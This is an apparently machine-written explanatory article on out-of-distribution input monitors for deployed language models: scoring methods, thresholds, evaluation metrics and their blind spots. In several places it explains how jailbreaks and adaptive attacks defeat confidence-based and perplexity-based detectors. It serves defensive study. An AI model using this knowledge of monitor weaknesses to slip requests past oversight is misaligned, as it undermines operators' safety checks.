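# Out-of-Distribution Detection for Inputs to Deployed Language Models, and Why It Misses Requests That Clash with Their Context

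## What an input monitor does and when a request clashes with its context

An input monitor is a program that scores each request to a deployed language model and flags the request if the score crosses a threshold. Companies run input monitors because a language model accepts almost any text, and its developers cannot test it on everything users will type. Some monitors look for known kinds of abuse. Others perform out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which measures how far a request departs from reference data and flags requests that differ too much. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the reference data, and OOD otherwise.

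OOD detection is attractive because nobody has to list the bad cases in advance, but it has trouble with requests made entirely of familiar parts. A hospital might use one language model both to maintain its databases and to answer patients' questions about their bills. An engineer in a database-maintenance session may type "Delete the old records and confirm when done" every week. The same sentence is out of place in a session where a patient has asked why a scan appears twice on an invoice, whether the patient typed it, a clerk typed it in the wrong window, or a stranger hid it in an uploaded document. A context-dependent mismatch is an input like this one, where the request and the session are each ordinary but their combination is odd. Context here means everything that surrounds the request: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), earlier turns, documents,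 tool results and the assigned task.

### From text to a score

If the sentence arrives in the billing session, its score depends on how much of the session the operator passes to the monitor. A monitor that receives only those eight words will compute the same score as in the maintenance session, because its input is identical. It might score the two cases differently if it also receives the conversation.

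Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually short words or pieces of longer ones. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the surrounding text. The list of numbers at a given layer is called a representation, and texts that the model handles in similar ways tend to have representations that lie close together. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a monitor can use them with little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a case study of misuse monitoring for Google's models, describes one such monitor, the activation probe, which is a small model trained on the internal states of the larger one.

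The last layer produces the logits, one raw score for every token that could come next. Logits can be of any size, positive or negative, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Say that after "Delete the old" the model gives a logit of 4 to "records", 2 to "files" and 1 to "invoices", and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities come to 84%, 11% and 4%. The highest of them, 84%, is the model's confidence. Adding ten to all three logits would leave the percentages exactly as they are, so confidence depends only on the gaps between logits and carries no trace of their overall level. A classifier that sorts requests into classes such as "billing" and "maintenance" works the same way, with one logit per class.

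Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, sort the scores that a monitor can compute from all this into three families:

- estimates of how probable the text is, for instance from its perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, which rises as text gets harder to predict;
- distances between the input's representation and those of the reference data, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much the reference data vary in each direction;
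- the model's own confidence, with low confidence as the warning sign.

Methods in every family end by comparing a score with a fixed threshold. Huang and colleagues use a score that is high on ordinary inputs, so their monitor flags anything below the threshold. Other work reverses the sign of the score and flags anything above the threshold.

### Setting the threshold

A scoring method yields only a ranked list, as Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, a survey that predates large language models, point out. Somebody still has to choose where to cut it. The usual way is to run the monitor on traffic that is known to be ordinary and look at the scores that come out. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, did this with 2,160 safe conversations from the same source as their monitors'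 training data. Their score $S(x)$ rises as a conversation $x$ looks more unsafe or more anomalous, and they choose the threshold $t_\alpha$ so that, over the safe conversations,

$$P(S(x) > t_\alpha) = \alpha$$

with $\alpha = 0.01$. In practice this means sorting the 2,160 scores and placing the threshold so that about 22 of them lie above it. No attack or failure enters the calculation. That is convenient when nobody knows what the next failure will look like, but it also means that the threshold promises nothing about how many bad inputs the monitor will catch.

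Production systems can be stricter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calibrated some of Anthropic's classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. (These classifiers look for a known danger, questions about chemical, biological and similar weapons, and they read the model's reply together with the request. They are evidence about how developers set thresholds, and not about OOD detection.)

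A threshold chosen to flag a certain share of benign cases in one sample may flag a different share in another. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) sets its threshold at the 90% quantile of scores on a small calibration set, aiming to flag one benign case in ten, and then reports the rate the threshold produces on other data. The paper also includes results for thresholds chosen on the evaluation data itself. This practice makes a monitor look better than it is, and the paper measures by how much by redrawing the calibration sample 500 times.

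The false-flag rate also depends on what the operator counts as one case. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), the monitor scores long agent sessions piece by piece and flags a session as soon as any piece crosses its threshold. The test sessions average nearly 19 scored pieces each. If every harmless piece had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, a harmless session of that length would have a 17% chance of at least one. Real scores within a session are probably correlated, which would lower the figure but not remove the problem. The researchers calibrate on whole sessions because one false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session. They also keep separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's replies.

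When an input crosses the threshold, the system may block the request or show the user a standard warning, and it may refer the case to a security team, as *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes. It may also just log the event for later study. The milder the consequence, the looser the threshold can be. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that uses little computation screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to one that uses more. Refusing 10% of requests would ruin the product, but a flag from the first classifier only leads to some extra computation. A later version ultimately flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

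If the hospital's monitor scores the deletion request on the ordinary side of the threshold, the request goes straight to the model.

### Recall, false positive rate, AUROC and FPR@95

Two numbers describe a monitor's performance at a given threshold. Recall is the share of inputs it should flag that it actually flags. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly flags. If a test contains 100 mismatched requests and 1,000 ordinary ones, and the monitor flags 40 of the mismatched requests and 10 of the ordinary ones, its recall is 40% and its false positive rate is 1%. Neither number means much alone, since a monitor that flags every input has perfect recall.

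AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen anomalous input as more anomalous than a randomly chosen ordinary one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

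AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but it can hide poor performance at the low false-alarm rates an operator cares about. A detector that ranks every mismatched request above 95% of ordinary traffic and below the remaining 5% has an AUROC of 0.95, yet it catches none of those requests at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary traffic. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes the same point about monitors that read internal activations. Across the four monitoring targets it examines, choices such as the scoring unit and calibration change the conclusion that AUROC suggests.

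FPR@95, the false positive rate at a threshold that gets 95% of one class right, causes more confusion because papers differ on which class they mean. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats in-distribution images as the positive class. The 95% is then the share of ordinary images that the detector accepts, and a "false positive" is an OOD image that it takes for ordinary, which most people would call a miss. According to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023), work on text usually follows this convention too. Other papers treat the anomalies as positive, as Feng and colleagues do with unsafe conversations. Some papers mix the two conventions. For example, *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, calls OOD samples positive but defines FPR@95 by the correct classification of 95% of the in-distribution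 data.

The difference is large in practice. Suppose a paper reports an FPR@95 of 30%. If the 95% refers to ordinary inputs, the detector flags 5% of ordinary traffic and misses 30% of the anomalies, which might be acceptable for a low-compute first screen. If the 95% refers to anomalies, the detector catches 95% of them but also flags 30% of ordinary traffic, and hardly anyone could deploy it. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because it stays the same whichever class counts as positive, provided the direction of the score is reversed too.

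### Out of which distribution?

All these measurements require someone to know which inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD). This is fairly easy for an image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal, since a photograph of a lorry shows none of them. A large language model has trained on much of the public web, and its developers rarely publish the training data. Huang and colleagues observe that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a supposedly OOD test set is OOD for the model. They add that the field has no agreed definition of OOD data for models that generate text. Dong and colleagues call defining it for a language model in general "very difficult, if not impossible". *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also describes the boundary as blurry.

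One solution is to study a simpler case in which the training data are known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses TinyStories, a corpus of stories written by the language model GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes, and inserts typing errors into a chosen percentage of the words. Those errors are almost certainly new to a character-level model trained from scratch on the clean stories. However, a misspelt story is very different from a request to a hospital's billing assistant.

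Feng and colleagues keep realistic conversations and control the monitor's training data instead. They train their own monitors on conversations that leave out seven kinds of failure, including lying about a failed tool call and extreme flattery, and then test on those seven. To check for leaks, they have another model search samples of the training data for the features that are supposed to be new. It usually reports them in fewer than 1% of cases, and most of those reports are errors. They concede that the underlying language models surely saw flattery and lies during their original training on web text, but argue that the later, specialised training matters more because that is where a monitor learns to separate safe from unsafe. Their results support this, since the safety classifiers they trained catch far fewer of the left-out failures than of the familiar ones.

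For an operator who did not train the model, the normal traffic of one application is a more practical reference. Dong and colleagues consider it feasible to define an input there as OOD if it is irrelevant to the application's main task or deviates strongly from its normal inputs. The hospital can collect a few months of billing sessions and treat them as normal. However, Chandola and colleagues warn that a region covering every kind of normal behaviour is very hard to draw, that normal behaviour changes over time, and that people with bad intentions adapt until they look normal. The operator must also decide what the reference should record. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that for language models a shift can lie in the goals or the form of the interaction as well as in the input text. A collection of billing requests without their conversations would not capture shifts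 in goals or form.

### An ordinary line in the wrong place

Statisticians and security engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In their survey, Chandola and colleagues divide anomalies into three types. A point anomaly stands out from the rest of the data by itself, such as a card payment far larger than any the cardholder has made before. A contextual anomaly, which Song and colleagues called a "conditional anomaly" in 2007, is anomalous in one context but normal in another. In the survey's example, a shopper spends $100 a week except at Christmas, when the bill reaches $1,000. A $1,000 bill in July is anomalous even though the amount has occurred before. A collective anomaly is a group of events that are unremarkable individually but suspicious together, such as a sequence of computer operations that amounts to a break-in followed by the copying of data.

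To define a contextual anomaly, the analyst has to split each case into contextual attributes, which fix the setting, and behavioural attributes, which describe what happened. The contextual attribute is the time of year for the shopper and the session for the hospital, and the behavioural attributes are the amount and the request. The analyst has to choose this split because the data do not determine it. Chandola and colleagues treat the choice as part of formulating the problem and say that defining a context is not easy in some domains. They add that most research on algorithms had dealt with simple anomalies, while the interesting ones in most applications were complex.

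*A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (Wittkopp, Wiesner and colleagues, 2021) studies the text logs that computers write about their own operation, and gives the example of a mail server. The lines "Start mail service", "Send mail" and "End mail service" are all routine. If "Send mail" appears before "Start mail service", something is wrong, because the server cannot send mail until the service is running. A program that checks each line against a list of normal lines will miss the error.

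It is harder to say how common such cases are. Wittkopp and colleagues also classified the anomalies in three public collections of supercomputer logs. In one of them, more than 91% counted as contextual at all but the strictest setting. But an anomaly could fall into several categories, and most of these contextual anomalies also stood out by their wording alone. The measure of context also leaves out the line itself and records only whether the surrounding lines tend to occur around anomalies. A detector could therefore do well on these logs without handling a case like the misplaced "Send mail".

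The type of anomaly a deletion request represents depends on the reference data. If the hospital builds its monitor on billing requests alone, a command to delete records is a point anomaly, and even a monitor that reads each request on its own may catch it. If the hospital pools the traffic from both jobs and builds one monitor on it, the command is common in the reference data and is anomalous only in relation to the session around it. Pooling is tempting because one monitor is cheaper to run than two, and a general-purpose assistant has no separate jobs by which to divide its traffic.

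### Unusual and harmful are different properties

An OOD detector estimates how unfamiliar an input is, while a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples, tries to estimate whether it is dangerous. Feng and colleagues have test sets in which unfamiliarity and danger occur separately. For one set, they machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, a language outside their monitors' training set. A monitor that combined a guard model with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of these conversations at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe ones. Another set contains 784 unsafe conversations from the same source as the training data, which are harmful in familiar ways.

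The engineer's deletion request is usual in a maintenance session, but it does serious damage if a court has ordered the hospital to keep those records. The same words are unusual in the billing session, though they may come from a patient who only wants expired card details removed from an account.

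## Scores computed from model confidence and logits

Using the logits to estimate how unusual a request is takes the least extra computation, because the model already produces them. Researchers designed most logit scores for image classifiers with a fixed list of $K$ classes, so the scores are easiest to define in that setting. The hospital could run a text classifier of this kind, with classes such as "billing" and "maintenance", and check its logits for signs that a request fits none of the classes.

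### The five main scores

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, is the model's confidence under another name:

$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ is 1 by default, and a higher value flattens the probabilities. A monitor flags the input if its MSP is too low. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which compares detectors on recordings of brain activity, states the underlying assumption that the highest probability will be lower on OOD data than on in-distribution data. Ordinary training does not ensure this, because it fits the classifier to the labels of the training data and does not directly control its confidence on other inputs.

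Entropy takes all the probabilities into account:

$$H(x) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Monitors flag high entropy for the same reason they flag low confidence.

Entropy, like confidence, ignores the overall level of the logits, which may throw away something useful. A request that resembles none of the classes might get low logits for all of them, and if they are all low by the same amount, the probabilities will look normal. Maximum logit, $\max_i z_i$, keeps the level by skipping softmax. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the level and also counts the other logits:

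$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

Low energy is supposed to mean an ordinary input. When one logit is far above the rest, it dominates the sum, and energy is close to the maximum logit with its sign reversed. Some algebra connects the three scores:

$$\log \mathrm{MSP}(x) = \frac{\max_i z_i + E(x)}{T}$$

*VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibrating neural networks, describes the same relation in words. Subtracting the largest logit from all the logits and then applying the energy formula gives the log of the confidence. An ordinary input should have a high maximum logit and a low energy. These offset each other in the formula, so confidence may hardly change when both of the other scores do, which is the main argument for preferring energy.

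One problem with the energy score is that the standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't tie the level of the logits to how familiar an input is. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, describes the usual fix, which is to train the network further with a penalty on ordinary inputs whose energy is above one margin and on OOD inputs whose energy is below another. This requires OOD examples. *TriScore* (2026) addresses another problem, which is that some classes get larger logits than others across all in-distribution data. If "billing" is one of these classes, billing requests will look more ordinary than they should. The remedy is to subtract each class's average logit on reference data before computing the energy.

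The newest of the five is LogitGap, from Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They noticed that ordinary images tend to produce one high logit and many low ones, while OOD images produce a lower peak and higher logits elsewhere, even when the average logit is about the same. Their score is the average distance from the largest logit to the others:

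$$\mathrm{LogitGap}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\left(z'_1 - z'_j\right)$$

where $z'_1, z'_2, \dots$ are the logits in descending order. A refined version uses only the top $N$ logits, because the logits of the least likely classes overlap heavily between ordinary and OOD images and mostly add noise. Like confidence, LogitGap stays the same if every logit rises by ten.

### One pair of inputs, several rankings

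These scores can disagree even on tiny examples. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compares an input A with logits [10, 9, 1] and an input B with logits [10, 8, 8]. The table extends this example to the other scores.

| Score | A: [10, 9, 1] | B: [10, 8, 8] | More anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, $T=1$ | 0.731 | 0.787 | A |
| Confidence, $T=2$ | 0.62 | 0.58 | B |
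| Entropy, $T=1$ | 0.58 | 0.67 | B |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 10 | tie |
| Energy, $T=1$ | −10.31 | −10.24 | B |
| LogitGap | 5 | 2 | B |

A has one close rival to the top class and one hopeless one, while B has two rivals at a moderate distance. At temperature 1 the close rival takes more probability than B's two rivals put together, so A gets the lower confidence. Raising the temperature gives distant logits more weight, and B falls behind. At very high temperatures, confidence is approximately

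$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\right)$$

where $\bar z$ is the average logit, and this ranks inputs exactly as LogitGap does.

The disagreement between confidence and energy also follows from the formula that connects them. If two inputs have the same maximum logit, the one with lower energy must have lower confidence, so it is more ordinary by energy and more anomalous by confidence. At temperature 2 the energies are −10.96 and −11.10, so the energy ranking changes too and the two scores still disagree.

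Which ranking is better depends on the anomalies the operator worries about. A's pattern is the suspicious one if they are requests that fall between billing and maintenance, but B's flatter pattern might be if they have nothing to do with either. It is hard to choose the score and temperature well without examples of the anomalies. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* proposes ODIN, which combines confidence at a changed temperature with a small nudge to the input. The nudge is computed from gradients and should affect in-distribution images more than OOD ones. It has no direct equivalent for text because tokens, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts, although a monitor could apply it to the numbers that represent the tokens inside the model.

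### When the classes are next tokens

A language model's "classes" are the tokens in its vocabulary, which number tens of thousands or more, and the model produces a new set of logits at every position in the text. The same formulas still apply, but the scores have a different meaning. Low confidence from a request classifier means that the request is hard to label, while low confidence from a language model means that several tokens could plausibly come next, which is true of much ordinary text. For example, dozens of words could follow "The patient asked about". In the middle of a stock phrase, confidence is high even if the phrase is in the wrong place.

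The designer of a monitor also has to choose which token positions to take logits from. Logits within the prompt measure how predictable each next token is, and logits after the prompt measure how much the prompt narrows down the reply. Long prompts have hundreds of positions, and the monitor has to combine the scores from them into one number.

In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of combining entropies over a prompt, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-7b. They took most of their measurements about two thirds of the way through the network, where they multiplied the internal state by the matrix that normally produces the final logits to get a rough early prediction of the next token. For separating ordinary chat prompts from openly harmful requests, a prompt's average entropy had an AUROC of 0.669 on Llama, 0.889 on Qwen and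 0.617 on Gemma. These results vary too much between models for the score to be much use on a new one.

Scores based on whether entropy rises or falls along the prompt worked better. One such score, the share of token-to-token steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts, had an average AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama and Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma over six pairs of datasets. However, the typical direction is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma, so the researchers had to estimate it from held-out data. The signal was also weaker at the last layer, which produces the ordinary logits that a monitor would use. The AUROC of a related score based on rank correlation fell from 0.796 to 0.458 there on Gemma.

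More worryingly, AUROC fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436 on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. The harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score measures how a prompt is constructed, not whether it is harmful. They describe it as a comparison with a chosen set of benign prompts, which also fits OOD detection in general.

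### The first token of the reply

Chen and colleagues use only the first token of the reply to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some jailbreaks create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, and others put the request in a form that the safety training did not cover. The researchers expected both kinds to make the model less confident about how to begin its reply. Their monitor flags a prompt if the probability of the most likely first token is below a threshold.

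The method adds two steps to widen the difference in first-token confidence between benign prompts and jailbreaks. The first puts a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", in front of the prompt. This raised confidence more on benign prompts than on jailbreaks. An analysis of Vicuna 7B suggests this is because the instruction contributed less to the first token when the prompt was a jailbreak. The second step is temperature scaling, which is needed because some models, including Llama 2, can give the first token a probability close to 1 on both kinds of prompt. The temperature was chosen on training data.

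The experiments used the 7B and 13B versions of the chat models Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. The baselines were the perplexity of the prompt; SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt; and GradSafe, which needs the model's gradients. The table gives AUROC for jailbreaks that a program optimised while keeping them readable. Both first-token columns include temperature scaling.

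| Model | Perplexity | SmoothLLM | GradSafe | First token | First token with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.817 | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.887 | 0.958 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.702 | 0.836 | 0.912 | 0.890 | 0.921 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.789 | 0.171 | 0.796 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.789 | 0.512 | 0.923 | 0.047 | 0.937 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.796 | 0.670 | 0.819 | 0.708 | 0.895 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.770 | 0.558 | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.747 |

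On Vicuna, the AUROC of 0.047 means that the jailbreak got higher confidence than the benign prompt in about 95% of pairs, the opposite of what the method assumes. Raw confidence, without temperature scaling, was also worse than chance on Vicuna 7B, with an AUROC of 0.162.

This is probably because these attacks search for a prompt that makes a chosen harmful reply, including its opening words, as probable as possible. If the search succeeds, the model will be very confident about its first token. An operator could flag high confidence instead of low on Vicuna, but the same change on Llama 2 13B would reduce the AUROC from 0.890 to 0.110. The operator couldn't know which direction to use for a particular model before seeing attacks on it.

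Nearly all of the recovery on Vicuna 7B comes from adding the instruction, with a result of 0.786 without temperature scaling and 0.796 with it. The instruction's wording matters somewhat. On Llama 2 7B, results ranged from 0.916 to 0.962 with four other instructions, compared with 0.887 with no instruction.

Results on other kinds of jailbreak were similar. For requests written in cipher, the first token alone scored from 0.303 on Vicuna 13B to 0.984 on Llama 2 13B, and adding the instruction narrowed the range to 0.822–0.991. For handwritten jailbreaks that set the model's instructions against each other, adding the instruction raised the range from 0.431–0.924 to 0.805–0.965. With attacks built against other models, the full method scored at least 0.877 on Llama 3 8B and 0.943 on ChatGPT-3.5.

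An attacker who knows how the monitor works can beat it. When Chen and colleagues optimised an attack against both Vicuna 7B and the monitor, AUROC fell to 0.476. It was still about 0.9 for attacks optimised in the same way on Llama 2 or Guanaco and then tried on Vicuna. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping the detection method secret, but this helps only until attackers learn the method.

Another monitor uses slightly more of the reply. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, observed that the first token of the reply usually has one or two likely candidates after a benign prompt and more after a successful jailbreak. They train a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the 50 highest log-probabilities at each of the reply's first five token positions to separate attacked prompts from benign ones.

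On Llama 2 it caught over 99% of two kinds of attack, with false positive rates of 0.25% and 0% on two benign datasets. On Vicuna 13B, recall ranged from 79% to 99% over four kinds of attack and the false positive rate was about 12%. Some companies reveal only the five highest log-probabilities at each position, so the researchers also built a version that uses those at 25 positions:

| Model | Recall | False positive rate |
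|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 13% |

The GPT-4 figures come from 40 attacks, so the true recall could be quite different. A false positive rate near 10% is about a hundred times what Cunningham and colleagues allowed for refusals, though it might be acceptable for a first screen.

This detector learns from labelled attacks, so it is closer to a guard model than to an OOD detector. Its success shows that the first few sets of logits contain information about jailbreaks, but the Vicuna results above suggest that a fixed formula such as entropy, which doesn't learn from examples, often can't extract it.

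### Uncertainty about the label and uncertainty about the source

Suppose the hospital's classifier correctly labels "Delete the old records and confirm when done" as "maintenance", with 99% confidence. The request may still have come from a billing session, and the confidence score doesn't reflect whether it did.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes label uncertainty (which of the known classes is correct) from OOD uncertainty (whether the input comes from the reference distribution at all). The probabilities over the known classes always add up to one, which leaves no probability for "none of these". Using these probabilities to detect OOD inputs assumes that the two kinds of uncertainty rise and fall together.

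Li and colleagues show with image models that the assumption can fail in both directions. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with a thousand classes, contain objects from several classes. Classifiers are uncertain about these photographs even though they come from the training distribution, and logit scores separated them from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In the other direction, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled pictures of dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Large ImageNet models did something similar with pictures of striped textures.

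The same problem has a geometric form. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that confidence and energy barely change if two inputs differ only in directions that the classifier's last layer ignores. Energy can never change by more than the logits do. Suppose the last layer multiplies the representation by a matrix $W$, and that two representations differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the directions that matter for classification and by at most $r$ in the rest. Then

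$$|E(x_1) - E(x_2)| \le \|W\|\,\varepsilon + \eta\, r$$

where $\eta$ measures how strongly $W$ responds to the remaining directions. If $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are small, the energies are nearly equal however large $r$ is within reason. A representation could therefore record clearly that a request came from a billing session without any effect on a score computed from the logits. The result probably has less force for next tokens than for a classifier with a handful of classes, since a last layer with tens of thousands of outputs ignores fewer directions.

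An obvious reply to Li and colleagues is to use a better estimate of uncertainty. Suppose the operator trains several models, or represents one model's parameters $\Theta$ by a probability distribution. The total uncertainty then splits in two:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\Theta[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big] + I(y;\Theta)$$

The first term on the right measures the ambiguity that remains even when the parameters are known. The second measures how much predictions vary across plausible parameters, and many researchers consider it the right sign of an unfamiliar input. Feng and colleagues apply a similar idea to guard models. They train several and use the highest score, hoping that the scores will differ on OOD conversations.

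Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited in-distribution data, the parameters would be certain and disagreement would vanish, although OOD inputs would still exist. In their test with three image classes, more training data made detection worse. This seems a good argument against defining OOD by disagreement, but a weaker one against using disagreement in practice, because real models have limited data and it may still help.

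They also tried adding a class for "anything else". One network learned keyboards and porcupines as its known classes and cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It later recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice, because the extra class covered only things similar to its examples. Outlier exposure, which trains a model to give flat probabilities on a set of outliers, also depends on its examples. In tests by Liang and colleagues, it cut the share of OOD images accepted as ordinary from 37% to 15%, at a setting that accepted 95% of ordinary images. Li and colleagues found that it also lowered accuracy on distorted but recognisable images by over ten percentage points.

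Their one test on language uses BART, a language model from before the chatbot era, trained on MultiNLI. Each item has two sentences, and the model predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BART got 96.3% of ordinary test items right. The OOD items came from SNLI, which is based on image captions, and QNLI, which is based on questions about Wikipedia articles. FPR@95 here is the share of OOD items the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ordinary items.

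| Score | FPR@95 on SNLI | FPR@95 on QNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.956 | 0.826 |
| Entropy | 0.957 | 0.827 |
| Maximum logit | 0.950 | 0.884 |
| Energy | 0.950 | 0.883 |

(The paper's text gives "above 0.95 and 0.92" for the two datasets. Its own table, reproduced here, supports the first figure approximately and contradicts the second.)

On SNLI the scores do no better than flagging 5% of all items at random, which would also give 0.95. On QNLI they catch between 12% and 17% of the OOD items. The QNLI result is the stronger evidence for the argument. SNLI uses the same three labels as MultiNLI, so a model that handles captions correctly should be confident about them, and many operators would not want them flagged. QNLI has a different task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, and BART's three labels do not fit it, yet the model was about as confident as usual on most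 of the items.

### Cost and benchmark results

These scores are still practical because they can add little running time. In a timing test on Llama 2, Chen and colleagues measured 394 seconds for the model alone, 396 with their monitor, 412 with a perplexity check and 1,568 with SmoothLLM. The instruction their method adds changes the replies that users see, but a monitor that only reads the first token's probability does not.

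Li and colleagues concede that simple methods such as MSP tend to give state-of-the-art results even on the more sophisticated benchmarks. Larger models also help. With plain confidence as the score, the share of OOD images accepted as ordinary in their hardest ImageNet comparison fell from 83% for a small network to 56% for the largest one they tried. A monitor that accepts over half of the anomalies would still need a second check.

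Which score is best depends on the test. *VOLTA* cites work from 2019 in which maximum logit consistently beat confidence on large-scale problems. Liang and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Confidence accepted 37% of OOD images there, against 48% for both maximum logit and energy, and LogitGap accepted 35%. With ImageNet as the ordinary data and CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the differences were smaller:

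| Score | Average AUROC | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.748 | 82% |
| Maximum logit | 0.770 | 77% |
| Confidence | 0.772 | 79% |
| LogitGap | 0.794 | 75% |

LogitGap does modestly better in both experiments. Liang and colleagues also prove that it cannot do worse than confidence, but the proof requires a temperature above $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For a thousand classes that is almost 2,000, and at that temperature the two scores rank inputs in nearly the same order, so the evidence for preferring LogitGap comes from the experiments. All of them use images, and the researchers leave text to future work.

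Recent evidence on text is less encouraging. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, tested energy on 12 collections of harmful or borderline prompts, with ordinary instructions as the reference data. AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.59, which is close to guessing. At a threshold that caught 95% of the harmful or borderline prompts, the detector also flagged between 92% and 100% of the ordinary ones. However, the logits came from a small classifier that reads text embeddings, and a full language model's next-token logits contain much more information. The results caution against relying on the energy of such a classifier to find harmful prompts.

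Of the 2026 experiments, the one by Nikolenko et al. comes closest to testing current language models, but its models have only seven or eight billion parameters. Its anomalies are harmful or adversarial prompts, as are those in Chen et al., Candogan et al. and Ganguly et al. None of the four papers tests a harmless request that doesn't fit its conversation.

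## Scores computed from text likelihood and internal representations

Confidence and energy scores summarize a model's prediction before the next token arrives. A monitor can also score a request by the probability the model assigned to each token in it, or by where the request lies among the model's internal representations. Neither method needs a fixed list of classes, so both are easier to apply to a general-purpose language model than most logit scores.

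### Perplexity and dilution

A token that had probability $p$ carries a surprise of $-\log p$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a token with a probability of 50% carries 0.7 nats and one with a probability of 1% carries 4.6. Perplexity averages the surprise over the $T$ tokens of a text and takes the exponential:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

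If every token has a negative log-likelihood of 2 nats, the perplexity is $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which is equivalent to choosing among about 7.4 equally likely tokens each time.

Because the score is an average over tokens, it barely changes when only a small part of the input is strange. Suppose a user pastes in a 1,000-token document with 990 ordinary tokens at 2 nats each and ten gibberish tokens at 8 nats each. The gibberish raises the average from 2 to 2.06 nats and perplexity from 7.4 to 7.8. Ordinary documents differ from one another by more than that, so no sensible threshold would catch the gibberish.

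The usual fix is windowed perplexity, in which the monitor computes perplexity separately for each run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest value. A window that lies exactly over the gibberish has a perplexity of $e^8$, or about 2,980. Windowing also causes more false alarms, because surnames, invoice numbers and pasted error codes produce short runs of unlikely tokens too, and a long document has hundreds of windows in which this can happen. The operator therefore has to calibrate the threshold on the highest window perplexity of each ordinary request.

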